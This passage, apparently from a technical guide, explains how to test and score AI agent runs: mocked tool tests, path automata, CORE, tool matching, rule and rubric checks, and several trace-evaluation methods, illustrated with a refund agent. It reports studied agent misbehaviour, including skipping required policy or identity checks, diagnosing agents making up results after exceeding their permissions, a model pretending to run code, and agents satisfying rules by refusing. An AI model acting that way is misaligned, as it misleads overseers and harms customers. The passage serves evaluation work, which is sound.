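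In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) measured this effect on six recorded incidents, including one in which an agent's refund amount came from the order number. They fixed the tool in each incident, then made 192 small changes to the fixed tools to see which the tests would catch. When the test replayed a recorded result for every model and tool call, it caught none, and this would be true of any system because the tool's code never runs in such a test. When the test replayed the model's request but ran the tool itself, it caught 51. Another 110 changes had no effect on the recorded cases, and the other 31 altered only details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label. None of the changes the tests missed let the unsafe action through. The incidents were short, the models were simulated, and Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together, so 51 out of 192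 is not a detection rate to expect elsewhere.

Developers leave a lot of this code untested. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the parts of the scaffold that handle the model's output in ten popular open-source agents. On average, the projects' own tests ran 44% of those lines and caught 34% of deliberately inserted faults, although all ten projects used mocks extensively. Kimi Code did best, catching 71% of the faults. Its developers had built reusable helpers that produce realistic model replies and tool results, so a mocked reply could pass through several parts of the scaffold without causing unrelated failures.

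Error recovery was among the least tested areas. Xiong and colleagues sampled 51 decision points in recovery code, and the tests tried every outcome at only nine of them. They also sampled 30 in policy checks, and the tests tried every outcome at 15. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap across 157 open-source agent projects. The projects rarely had tests for failures that involve several tool calls, like the refund agent's double payment after a timeout.

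### Nine runs on a simulated cloud

Akshathala and colleagues worked with MontyCloud, a company whose agents manage other companies' cloud computing. During testing, the agents had completed tasks but departed from policy, which the existing evaluation did not detect. The team's framework has four "pillars": the model, memory, tools and the environment, which includes permissions and guardrails. It compares logs with the expected behaviour, monitors runs for violations and adds scores from an LLM judge.

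They tried it on three invented scenarios, running each one three times with GPT-4o as the model and Mem0 as the memory. In the first, an agent had to cut cloud costs by 30% by shutting down underused machines. In the second, it had to secure a storage folder that had exposed sensitive data to the public for five days. In the third, several agents had to work out why a payment service had slowed down. The team wrote the list of expected steps for each scenario.

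| Measure | Cutting costs | Exposed data | Slow payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From the logs** | | | |
| Task completed | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Diagnosis before action (tool order) | 100% | 33% | 53% |
| Policy look-up before action | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Look-up of dependent services before action | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Memory precision | 33.7% | 30.0% | 75.6% |
| Memory recall | 37.9% | 13.1% | 50.7% |
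| Memory F1 | 31.1% | 18.1% | 51.3% |
| Average failures, all four pillars | 3.3 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| **From the LLM judge** | | | |
| Completion | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Safety | 85% | 85% | 100% |
| Overall | 72% | 85% | 100% |

The agent completed the task in all three runs of the exposed-data scenario, but it diagnosed the problem before acting, as required, in only one. Its memory recall was 13.1%, meaning that it made about one in eight of the memory look-ups on the team's list. It also never looked up which services depended on the folder before changing access to it, although keeping authorised services running was part of the task. A test that checked only for completion would have missed these failures.

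The cost-cutting result shows the opposite problem. The agent completed nothing because it stopped to ask for permission before shutting machines down. The policies in that scenario covered approval for changes, so stopping may well have been right.

The LLM judge did worst on the slow payments scenario, which it scored at 100% for completion, safety, memory and reasoning. According to the logs, one run in three completed the task, no run looked up the policy before acting, and machines in live use changed state despite the guardrails. Across the three scenarios, the judge ranked those with more failures higher. Akshathala and colleagues still suggest an LLM judge for continuous monitoring, partly because it cost only about $0.06 for all three scenarios. These results are a strong reason to combine it with log checks, at least until someone has calibrated it against human verdicts.

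The team also tried a judge that cost about 16 times as much, an auditor agent that asks each agent to demonstrate its abilities and then inspects the logs. The auditor passed the cost-cutting agent on all six tests and noted that it adhered to policies, but in the actual runs that agent had looked up the policy only one time in three. An agent that can do something on request may still not do it unprompted.

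The team calls the policy look-up "policy adherence", so a score of 0% means the agents never consulted the policy first, not that they broke every rule in it. The F1 of 31.1% for cutting costs is lower than both precision and recall, which is impossible for a single run, so the team probably calculated F1 for each run and then averaged the results.

Nine runs are far too few to estimate how often an agent fails. An agent with a 37% chance of completing a task will succeed in all three of three runs about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). One success in three runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the true success rate. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so the percentages can't be used to judge current models. Akshathala and colleagues acknowledge that their expected steps may leave out other valid solutions, so some of the failures they counted may have been harmless.

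A single counterexample disproves a general claim. If one run completes its task without the required diagnosis, that shows that a completion score can miss skipped steps, whichever model produced the run. If a judge gives full marks for completion when most of the runs were incomplete, its scores need checking.

### Why part scores do not fix the system score

Suppose a correct refund needs four things to work: the choice of tool, the arguments, `find_order` and the memory. Each works in 95% of runs. If their failures are independent, all four work in 0.95⁴ ≈ 81.5% of runs.

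The parts may not fail independently. Each of the four parts fails in 5% of runs. If no two parts ever fail in the same run, 4 × 5% = 20% of runs fail and 80% succeed. If all four always fail together, perhaps because long, rambling messages confuse every part, 5% of runs fail and 95% succeed. With no information about dependence, the success rate could be anywhere from 80% to 95%. The range widens as the chain gets longer. For ten parts that each succeed in 95% of runs, the possible range is 50% to 95%, and independence gives 60%.

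The true rate can even fall below 80%, because the calculation depends on two further assumptions. The first is that each part does as well in real runs as in its own test. But `find_order` might handle 95% of neatly typed order numbers and do worse with numbers the model copied from a customer's complaint. The second is that a run succeeds whenever all its parts do, which wasn't true when a customer gave a stranger's order number.

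Retries raise the chain's success rate. If each part gets a second, independent attempt whenever it fails, both attempts fail only 0.05² = 0.25% of the time, and the chain works 99.0% of the time. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the agent notices every failure and that repeated errors are independent, whereas a model that misreads a delivery date once will probably misread it again.

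*When to Intervene?* (2026) gives more realistic recovery rates. Agents recovered without help from 54.8% of 1,202 errors in desktop-computer tasks and from 32.8% of 201 errors in web tasks. If the refund agent's four parts recovered independently, the chain would work 91.3% of the time at the desktop rate and 87.2% at the web rate, compared with 81.5% without recovery. The refund agent's own rate could be quite different, and it can't take back a payment once the money has reached the customer.

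### Building a system from the best parts

In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) tested whether combining the models that score best on each job produces the best system. They used real hospital records of patients with abdominal pain and split diagnosis into three jobs: ordering tests, interpreting laboratory results and naming the disease. They ran eight models on 1,190 cases, combined the best model for each job into a "Best of Breed" system, and compared it with other systems on 1,190 new cases.

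The Best of Breed system diagnosed 67.7% of cases correctly. The best of the other multi-agent systems reached 77.4%, and the best single model doing all three jobs reached 75.6%. The researchers picked those two by their scores on the same cases, which slightly inflates their results. But Best of Breed also had lower diagnostic accuracy than 23 of the 25 other multi-agent systems, so the way the researchers picked the top performers can't explain the result.

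Most of the failures happened where one agent handed over to the next. In 7.1% of cases, the agent that ordered tests stopped before it had essential information. In 13.9%, the diagnosing agent tried to order tests itself, which it was not allowed to do, and then made up the results. The top multi-agent system made up results in only 0.4% of cases.

Bedi and colleagues blame poor compatibility between models from different companies, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The way they chose the parts probably mattered too. They chose the test-ordering model because it covered many of the recommended kinds of test with few orders, but across all the systems this measure had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06). They also scored each model's diagnoses when it had ordered its own tests, so the model they chose for diagnosis hadn't been tested on another model's orders.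 Although the experiment covers only one such combination, four diseases and one hospital, with models that are now old, it clearly shows that good scores for the parts can be a poor guide to how the whole system performs.

Memory systems show a milder mismatch between component scores and whole-system results. The models in *MemReader* scored best on updating facts and on most measures of storing them, but an older system, MemOS, answered the most questions correctly. *MemReader* suggests that answers may also depend on how a system retrieves facts and on the model that writes the reply.

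*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that required several searches, a small model (8 billion parameters) scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components, using F1 to measure overlap with the correct answer. The effect of a component also depended on which others were present. In one set of runs, adding structured reasoning to tools alone lowered the score by 0.068, but adding it to tools, planning and reflection raised the score by 0.094. Liu acknowledges that individual reversals like this could be due to chance.

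The penalty for adding components was smaller with more capable models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, tools alone scored 0.396 and the full set scored 0.398, which is nearly the same. Liu's components were mostly instructions in the prompt, and each run had at most four steps, so a company with a strong model and a real database may see no penalty. To find out, it would have to run the whole agent with and without each component.

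## Checking a run against a list of permitted paths

The most direct way to judge the path of a whole run is to check whether it is on a list of permitted paths. For the refund agent, such a list soon becomes too long to write, but a more compact description can cover the same paths.

### Counting the refund agent's paths

The refund agent has five tools, so it can make eight calls in 5^8 = 390,625 different sequences, not counting differences in order numbers and amounts. Most are useless, such as eight messages in a row, and a tester would list only the acceptable ones. The shortest acceptable paths are those in the kettle case, which have five calls each. There are six of them, one for each order of the three checks (3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). With six independent checks, there would be 6! = 720.

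Allowing harmless repeats makes the list longer. Suppose the shop lets the agent repeat checks, as long as it makes all three before it pays and the run has at most eight calls. The list then has 732 paths: 6 with five calls, 36 with six, 150 with seven and 540 with eight. If the shop sets no limit on the number of calls, the list is infinite.

Testers of ordinary software ran into this problem decades ago. Path coverage requires a set of tests to run every path through a program. In their survey of test coverage, Zhu, Hall and May (1997) explain that this requirement is too strong for most programs, because a loop can create infinitely many paths, and that meeting it still would not guarantee a correct program. Even when the number of repetitions is limited, there can be too many paths to test. Gay's lecture slides, *Path coverage* (2016), give an example with a loop that repeats at most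 20 times. Covering every path would take about 3.66 quadrillion tests, or 116,000 years at 1,000 tests per second.

Testers instead settled for a subset of paths, such as those that go round each loop no more than a fixed number of times. *Structured Testing* (Watson and McCabe, 1996) describes a small "basis" set of paths that can be combined mathematically to produce all the others. The basis set for a short program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers has three paths.

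The shop's problem is easier than path coverage in one respect, because the shop only has to recognise an acceptable path when the agent takes one, not run every path. It can recognise one without a list of permitted paths.

### From a list to an automaton

A finite automaton is a set of states connected by arrows, each labelled with an action. If the current state has no arrow for an action, the automaton does not permit that action there. For the refund agent, the state has to record which of the three checks have succeeded. That takes 2³ = 8 states, plus one each for "customer paid" and "customer told". These ten states cover all 732 paths. They also cover every longer path of the same kind, because repeating a check leads back to the same state. With six checks, 66 states would cover all 720 orders and any repeats.

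A tester can therefore still judge a path with an automaton, even though nobody can list every permitted path. However, this automaton roughly doubles in size with each independent check, and the designer has to decide which arrows to include. A missing arrow causes the same problem as a missing line in a list. If the designer didn't anticipate that the agent might ask for a photo of the cracked kettle, a sensible run that includes this question will fail.

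For complex tasks, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, like Anthropic, advises judging the outcome instead of enforcing a sequence. The tasks in *GISAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use mapping software, have many equally valid paths, which differ in the order of independent steps and in the choice between interchangeable operations. An automaton can easily allow for different orders, but the designer has to know in advance which operations are interchangeable. *GISAgentBench* leaves defining interchangeable operations to future work.

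### How CORE scores a run

Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis (2025), in *CORE*, turn an automaton into a set of scores. Their method has five steps.

1. The tester defines a task by its prompt, its starting state and the possible actions. An action is a tool together with its arguments, so refunding $60 and refunding $600 are different actions.
2. The tester builds an automaton for that task.
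3. A program follows the run through the automaton and labels each call. A call that leads to a new state is progress, and one that leaves the state unchanged is a harmless repetition. A call with no arrow is harmful. After a harmful call the automaton stays where it was, so a later correct call can still make progress.
4. The program removes the harmless repetitions and keeps everything else. The result is the condensed path.
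5. The program compares the condensed path with the reference paths, which reach the end without repetitions or harmful calls. The refund agent has six.

Michelakis and colleagues define a read, a call that only looks something up, as one that leaves the state unchanged. Applied literally in step 4, this definition would remove all three of the refund agent's checks from the path. The shop's automaton avoids this problem because its states record what the agent has checked as well as what is in the database. The first successful `verify_identity` call therefore changes the state and counts as progress, while a second counts as a repetition.

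Suppose the refund agent verifies the customer, looks up the order twice and requests a refund before reading the policy. The guardrail blocks that request. The agent then reads the policy, pays $60 and messages the customer. It has made seven calls, and the condensed path has six, one of them harmful. The closest reference path has five.

| Metric | Formula | This run |
|---|---|---|
| Path correctness | 1 − 2d / (m + n + d) | 1 − 2/12 ≈ 0.83 |
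| Harmful-call rate | h / m | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| Prefix criticality | 1 − [(1 − β) / (1 − β^m)] × (sum of β^k over the harmful calls) | ≈ 0.87 |
| Efficiency | r / t | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 |

In these formulas:

- m and n are the lengths of the condensed path and the reference path.
- d is the edit distance, the smallest number of calls to insert, delete or replace to turn one path into the other.
- h is the number of harmful calls, and k is the position of each one in the condensed path, counting from 0.
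- β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much more an early mistake costs than a late one. The example uses 0.5.
- t is the number of calls in the whole run, repetitions included, and r is the length of the longest reference path that is no longer than the run.

A higher score is better for every metric except the harmful-call rate. When there are several reference paths, path correctness is the run's best score against any of them. CORE's fifth metric averages path correctness with a measure of whether the calls that the run and the reference path share came in the same order.

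Michelakis and colleagues give a shorter example, in which the agent's condensed path is A, B, X, C and the reference is A, B, C. Deleting X makes the paths equal, so the distance is 1 and path correctness is 1 − 2/(4 + 3 + 1) = 0.75. They also propose a more forgiving version, which replaces the harmful call X with the harmless read B and accepts the repaired path, A, B, B, C, as a reference. The same run scores 0.78 against this reference. Both references are one edit away from the run, and the second gives a higher score only because it is longer, so small differences in path correctness mean very little.

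#### What the scores leave out

Path correctness weights all edits equally. If the refund agent does everything right but forgets to message the customer, its path is one call short and it scores 1 − 2/(4 + 5 + 1) = 0.80, which is worse than the 0.83 it got for trying to pay before reading the policy. The harmful-call rate ranks the two runs correctly, so a tester needs to read the scores together. Michelakis and colleagues recommend reporting them separately and, if someone insists on a single number, choosing weights that reflect the risks of the deployment.

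Prefix criticality penalises early mistakes more heavily, on the assumption that they do more damage because they can spoil later steps. If the harmful call in the example had come first, the score would have been 0.49 instead of 0.87. The assumption makes sense for a robot that opens the wrong valve at the start of a job. It suits the refund agent less well, because a wrong payment costs the shop the same amount whenever it happens.

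CORE also scores attempted and executed violations the same way. Without the guardrail, the early refund in the example would have gone through, and the shop would have paid twice. The automaton would still have stayed where it was after the first refund, so all four scores would have been identical. To find out which payments were made, the shop has to check the final state.

An automaton that tracks only the agent's calls can also miss failures. It would advance after `verify_identity` even if the tool returned "not verified". In a simulation, the tester can set each result in advance. With live systems, the automaton's transitions have to depend on the results as well as the calls.

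Path correctness still uses the list, because it compares the run with every reference path. A shop with six independent checks would again have 720 of them. The harmful-call rate and prefix criticality need only the automaton. A larger shop could avoid the list for path correctness too, by using an algorithm that searches the automaton for the closest permitted path without writing out all the paths.

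### CORE against final-state checks

Michelakis and colleagues tested eight models in a range of simulated worlds, with about ten tasks in each. They compared their scores with two checks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, one for whether the final state is right and one for whether the run contains the calls the task requires. The table shows averages for seven of the worlds.

| World | Right final state | Required calls present | Path correctness | Harmful calls per run |
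|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | 100% | 43.6% | 0.41 | 3.1 |
| Web browsing | 100% | 57.6% | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| Checking usernames and passwords | 100% | 76.7% | 0.71 | 1.2 |
| Bank transactions | 75.1% | 82.2% | 0.83 | 1.3 |
| Sending messages | 66.7% | 100% | 0.73 | 2.3 |
| Arithmetic | 60.0% | 67.5% | 0.57 | 2.8 |
| Robot arm | 22.9% | 2.1% | 0.45 | 2.5 |

In the legal-compliance world, every run ended in the right state, but path correctness averaged only 0.41. In one task, the agent had to check whether the terms of service banned fraud and, if so, enforce the ban. It enforced the ban without checking. The terms did ban fraud, so the final state was right, as it is when the refund agent skips `verify_identity` for an honest customer.

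However, the 100% and the 0.41 are on different scales. The 100% is the share of runs that passed, while the 0.41 is an average similarity, so it does not mean that 41% of the paths were correct. A single mistake also lowers path correctness more on short tasks. Leaving out one call gives a score of 0.50 on the fraud task, which has a reference path of two calls, but 0.80 for the refund agent, which has five.

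The check for required calls had already exposed most of the problems in the legal world, where fewer than half the runs passed it. A tester who wants to catch skipped checks may therefore not need an automaton. The automaton is more useful for catching calls that should not have been made. In the messaging world, every run contained the required calls, but there were also more than two harmful calls per run on average. One agent, asked to send an urgent message from Alice to Bob, sent it three times, which is equivalent to a refund agent paying a customer three times.

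The models were small or cheap even by 2025 standards, ranging from Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters to OpenAI's o4-mini, and Michelakis and colleagues left larger ones to future work. Current agents would make fewer of these mistakes, so the percentages are a poor guide to how they would perform. But the results show that agents can skip many checks and still get a perfect final-state score.

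The researchers also checked each automaton by hand, one for every task. With one automaton per task, the 300 test cases that check whether the refund agent stays within its task would need 300 automata. The shop could use its single ten-state automaton for all of them, but that one ignores amounts and reasons, so it would pass a run that made all three checks and then paid $40 for a missed morning. The shop would also need to check the payments.

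### Learning the reference from good runs

Some researchers build the automaton from recorded runs instead of writing it by hand. Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, start with two to ten runs known to be correct. They merge the runs into one graph and treat the steps that every route to the end passes through as essential and the rest as optional. A new run passes if it contains all the essential steps in the right order, with anything else in between.

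They tested the method on an agent that operates the code editor VS Code through its screen. After learning from three runs, the method correctly sorted 25 others into 11 passes and 14 failures. The agent's own reports of success or failure were right 82% of the time. The test was very small, and 11 of the 14 failures came from one artificial bug, a missing extension. The method was also much worse at explaining failures than at detecting them. It correctly attributed only one of the three failures that were the agent's fault.

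A method like this learns what the agents happened to do, which may differ from what the shop requires. If the agents in all three example runs verified the customer before looking up the order, a run with the lookup first would fail, although the shop allows it. If an agent in one example had skipped `read_policy` and still paid the right amount, the method would treat reading the policy as optional. A person has to inspect the learned steps before using them as a test, though that is still less work than drawing 300 automata.

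Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to coding agents in *AgentLens*, on a much larger scale and with newer models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. They merged at least five successful runs for each of 47 programming tasks and scored other runs against the result. The score also reflects whether the agent moved sensibly from exploring the code to changing it and then testing it. Of 1,136 runs whose final code passed the tests, they classed 122 (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent had, for example, retried blindly or never checked its work. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models.

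The gap between a good result and a good path therefore persists beyond the small models that Michelakis and colleagues tested, but its size is less certain. Sahoo and colleagues based their cutoff on the score that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot, so a Lucky Pass is roughly a passing run that looks like a failing one. A different cutoff would give a different percentage of Lucky Passes. Their reference for each task consists of passing runs, some of which may have been lucky too.

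*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) learns automata in milliseconds and uses them to predict an agent's next step, predict failures and stop bad runs early. These are "directly-follows" automata, which record which step comes straight after which. That may be enough for prediction, but it is risky for enforcing the shop's requirement. If a state records only the latest call, an automaton learned from traces where `issue_refund` follows `read_policy` will permit the refund whether or not the agent verified the customer earlier.

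### Looser matching

Most developers use something simpler than an automaton. *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), describes three ways to compare a run with one list of expected calls. An exact match, the default, allows no differences. An in-order match requires the expected calls in the given order but allows other calls in between. An any-order match requires only that the expected calls appear somewhere in the run.

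A still looser method compares only the set of tools, ignoring order, arguments and repeats. Red Hat's *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (Donheiser, 2026) recommends this for routine tests. The next table shows the results of all four methods and the ten-state automaton on five runs of the refund agent. The expected list is `verify_identity`, `find_order`, `read_policy`, `issue_refund`, `send_message`.

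| Run | Acceptable? | Exact | In order | Any order | Tool set | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the expected list | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Finds the order before verifying identity | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Looks up the order twice | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Pays first, then makes the checks | No | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
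| Makes the checks, then pays twice | No | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Exact matching rejects two good runs. The any-order and tool-set methods accept both bad runs, and in-order matching rejects one good run and accepts one bad one. In-order and any-order matching can require a call but cannot forbid one, and the shop's most important requirement forbids payment before the checks. Anthropic's sample refund test has the same gap. It doesn't fix the order of the required calls, so that part of the test would pass an agent that paid before verifying.

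A tester can also supply several expected lists. *AuditKIT* (2026), a software kit for evaluating models and agents, scores the run against whichever list fits it best. It describes the result as an optimistic measure, not independent evidence of success, because the program chooses the list after seeing the run. Adding another list can raise a run's best score but never lower it. CORE's path correctness is optimistic in the same way.

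Tool sets are good at catching a different problem, an agent that uses the wrong tools altogether. Donheiser's example is an agent that, after an update, runs a web search whenever a user says "Hello". The expected set for a greeting is empty, so any tool call fails the test. An any-order match would miss this because it only checks that the expected calls are present, and here there are none. Red Hat suggests repeating each request eight times and passing the agent if it picks the right tools often enough, for example in 85% of runs. That threshold is reasonable when the failure is an unnecessary search, but far too lenient when it is a payment made without an identity check.

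Even these simple lists need upkeep. Red Hat advises reviewing the expected tools whenever developers add a tool, change the prompt or switch models. It says that if an agent changes every week, the lists become outdated faster than they add value.

There is some evidence that tool sets are related to success. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed about 7,000 runs by 22 models on 108 office and programming tasks. For each task, Lee collected the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, and measured how closely each run matched them using Jaccard similarity:

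Jaccard similarity = tools in both sets / tools in either set

If the refund agent skips `read_policy` but uses its other four tools, its similarity to the full set of five is 4/5 = 0.8. Lee compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, which rules out differences in ability or difficulty. On average, similarity to the common set was 0.060 higher in the successful runs. Lee argues that drifting away from the common tools causes failure. But the gap only became detectable about three-quarters of the way through a run, so agents may instead be turning to unusual tools after something has already gone wrong.

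An unusual set of tools is a useful warning under either explanation. Lee estimates that if the third of runs that least match the common set were restarted three-quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 percentage points. The refund agent could be restarted safely only before it has paid, because a restarted run could pay again.

The similarity score is much less useful for testing whether a path was acceptable. Successful runs used very similar sets of tools in only 58% of the tasks, so in the rest an unusual set may be fine. Lee also deliberately ignores order, arguing that it adds noise when predicting success, so a refund agent that pays before making its three checks has a Jaccard similarity of 1 with one that makes them first.

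## Checking a run against rules and rubrics that allow many paths

A tester can write down what a run must achieve and what the agent must never do, rather than list acceptable paths, and leave everything else to the agent. A run that meets these requirements passes even if the agent does something the tester didn't think of, such as asking for a photo of the damage.

### A test case with five fields

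In this illustrative example, a customer who already received $20 for a broken kettle lid now wants a refund for the whole $60 kettle. The shop owes her another $40.

| Field | For this refund |
|---|---|
| Starting facts | A genuine customer bought one $60 kettle, which arrived damaged six days ago. The shop has already refunded $20. Its policy refunds damaged goods within 30 days, minus any earlier refund. All the tools work normally. |
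| Required outcome | The payment records show one new refund of $40. The customer knows the amount and why it isn't $60. |
| Permitted variation | The agent may make the three checks in any order, repeat them, ask for a photo and word its messages as it likes. |
| Forbidden behaviour | Requesting a refund before all three checks have succeeded, for any other amount, or twice. Promising anything the policy doesn't offer. |
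| Evidence needed | Payment records from before and after the run. Every tool call in order, with its arguments, result and guardrail decision. Every message to the customer. |

The note on permitted variation is for whoever writes the checks. They can invent a few unusual but acceptable runs, such as one with two order look-ups and a photo, and confirm that they all pass.

Testers need to decide what evidence to collect before the run, since they can't recover what the scaffold never recorded. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that detailed logs do not always provide enough evidence. For example, a log might give the time and cost of every call but omit what `verify_identity` returned, so testers could see that the agent ran the check but not whether the customer passed it.

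### Which requirements need a judge

The next step is to sort the requirements by the kind of check they need.

| Requirement | Kind of check |
|---|---|
| There is exactly one new refund, of $40 | Final state |
| The agent requests no refund before all three checks have succeeded | Rule on the trace |
| It requests no other amount and no second refund | Rule on the trace |
| Every amount in its messages appears in a tool result | Rule on the trace |
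| Its reply explains why the refund is $40 and not $60 | Rubric |
| Its reply promises nothing the policy doesn't offer | Rubric |

A program can check the first four. Only the last two need a person or an LLM judge.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules on the trace in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen before, after or throughout a sequence of events. One rule for the refund agent could be:

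`G(issue_refund → F send_message)`

G means "at every point in the run" and F means "at some later point", so whenever the agent pays, it must later message the customer. Other rules count calls or check their arguments. The shop's guardrail already applies the three-checks rule before each payment, but a program can apply the message rule only after the run ends, because the agent may still send the message until then.

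Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on invented workflows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. The researchers derived the rules from one correct run per task, so the checks may have penalised some harmless changes in order.

As with the tests of out-of-task requests, an agent can satisfy some rules by refusing. Elkoussy and Perez used a rule that every name, file path and number in an answer must appear in a tool result. A stricter prompt made the larger models satisfy this rule more often, mostly because they refused to answer. An evaluation therefore needs to pair each prohibition with an outcome the agent must achieve.

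The same kind of rule can miss a false statement. If the refund agent pays $40 and writes "I have refunded $60", the amount passes because `find_order` returned a price of $60. In the experiment, the rule accepted 20.9% of answers, while an LLM judge that checked whether the trace supported every claim accepted 6.4%.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions. For one run by an airline agent, this produced 68 rules about replies and 36 about workflow. The agent had cancelled a customer's two duplicate bookings, and the benchmark gave it full marks. The checks found that it had sent messages and tool calls together, which its instructions forbade, and had made subjective comments about the customer's itinerary. It had also not looked up the bookings again afterwards, but that step came from a plan the language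 model had predicted. Someone who knows the business should decide which extracted rules are firm requirements.

### Why a good score must not cancel a failed rule

Suppose the guardrail is off and the agent pays the customer $40 before verifying her identity, then makes the checks and writes an excellent explanation. If the six requirements above have equal weight, the run scores 5/6, or 83%. A run that does everything right except explain the $40 gets the same score, even though its agent only needs to write a better message and the first agent would pay an impostor.

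The shop can avoid this by multiplying the three results:

Run score = final-state checks (1 or 0) × rules (1 or 0) × rubric score (0 to 1)

The first run now scores 0, and the second scores 0.5 if it meets one of the two rubric items. The judge's score only distinguishes between runs that have passed the other checks.

The order of the calls is recorded, and a well-written reply can't change it. A judge can also be badly wrong. One gave full marks to the cloud runs that Akshathala and colleagues had logged as incomplete. When a rule fails a run that everyone considers acceptable, the shop should correct the rule and regrade every run, not let the judge overrule it in one case.

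Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in another paper called *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench and rejected any successful run with a serious violation, such as breaking the policy or misstating it to the customer. Depending on the model and task, 27% to 78% of the reported successes had at least one such violation. The share of tasks that a model passed four times in a row was 18% to 58% before these runs were rejected and 2% to 24% after. GPT-5 judged the violations, so these figures include its mistakes. The researchers also read 131 cases themselves and found some faults in the benchmark.

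### TRACE: scoring a path without a reference

A tester may also want to know whether the agent wastes steps, invents facts or gets stuck when a tool fails. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, score these qualities without a reference path. Their method, TRACE, stores every tool call with its arguments and result in an "evidence bank". An LLM judge then uses the bank to produce three scores:

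- **Efficiency:** the judge picks out the smallest set of stored results that supports the final answer. If four of five results are necessary, efficiency is 4/5 = 80%.
- **Hallucination:** the judge checks whether the agent's written reasoning at each step follows from the results it had by then. The score is the share of steps where it doesn't.
- **Adaptivity:** after a tool fails, the judge checks whether the agent acknowledges the failure and tries a sensible alternative.

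The efficiency score could be misleading for the refund agent. Verifying the customer's identity doesn't show that the shop owes her $40, so the judge might count `verify_identity` as waste. The shop would have to tell the judge that the three checks are always necessary.

To validate TRACE, Kim and colleagues took correct runs from two benchmarks, had GPT-4o reorder steps where the order didn't matter, and inserted flaws so they could check the judge's verdicts against them. On the main set of 761 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 identified wasted steps with 94.6% accuracy using the evidence bank, compared with 86.1% when it read the whole run without the bank. Its accuracy on hallucinations rose from 89.7% to 95.2%. On a second set of 735 runs, which tested only efficiency, the bank made almost no difference to the larger judge models' accuracy.

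Kim and colleagues also scored groups of equally good runs that differed only in the order of their calls. With Claude as judge, TRACE gave them an average efficiency of 98.7%. PIPA, an earlier method that checks whether each step is consistent with the one before, gave them 77.3%. This is good evidence that TRACE does not penalise runs for taking different paths.

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Only 251 of the 761 runs had inserted hallucinations, so a judge that never reported a hallucination would be right about every step of the other 510 runs and score at least 67%. Flaws that a language model inserts on purpose may also be easier to spot than the ones agents produce themselves.

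Kim and colleagues applied TRACE to real agents and found differences that accuracy scores didn't show. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini both answered about 53% of questions correctly, but GPT-4.1 adapted to 81% of tool failures and o3-mini to 63%.

### The process compliance score

Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, turn the recommended process for a task into a checklist of yes/no questions. An LLM judge reads the whole trace and answers them. The process compliance score is the share of questions answered "yes", and a weighted version counts riskier steps more heavily. The questions are meant to be independent, so that an agent that takes a wrong turn early can still earn points later.

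In one task, agents had to find the total points scored by Formula One drivers over 28 in a race, and were graded on a 12-question checklist. GPT-4.1 found the right answer and met 11 of the 12 requirements, for an unweighted score of 92%. Its weighted score was 84%, because it added up the points itself instead of running code, which was mandatory. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97% but gave the wrong answer. o3-mini scored 25%. It pretended to run code and never looked up the race calendar.

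The study covered only 20 tasks and 133 questions. GPT-4.1, the best judge, agreed with people on 95.6% of answers for the 15 public tasks and 98.1% for the five new ones. Gritta and colleagues noticed that verdicts were less consistent on ambiguous questions.

The score is useful for comparing agents, but GPT-4.1 scored 84% despite skipping a mandatory step. A shop should make an identity check a firm rule rather than one question among many. A program could also use the trace to answer many of these questions, such as whether the agent ran any code.

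### LiteTrajEval: finding where a run went wrong

A failed run can have dozens of steps, and developers need to know which one to fix. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, describe LiteTrajEval, which Huawei uses on its own agents. It has four stages:

1. **Rule profile.** A program collects outputs from past runs, replaces details such as dates and ID numbers with standard placeholders, and groups near-identical outputs. A language model then writes rules that label certain outputs as warnings or errors. Developers need to do this only once for each type of agent, unless the outputs change.
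2. **Failure signals.** For each new run, a program applies the rules and marks suspicious steps, together with related steps nearby.
3. **Compressed trace.** The program shortens the trace to 50,000 characters. It condenses long tool results and replaces repeated text with references. If the trace is still too long, it cuts ordinary steps before warnings, and warnings before errors.
4. **One judge call.** An LLM judge reads the compressed trace with the signals and a rubric. It returns the steps that probably caused the failure, an explanation and scores.

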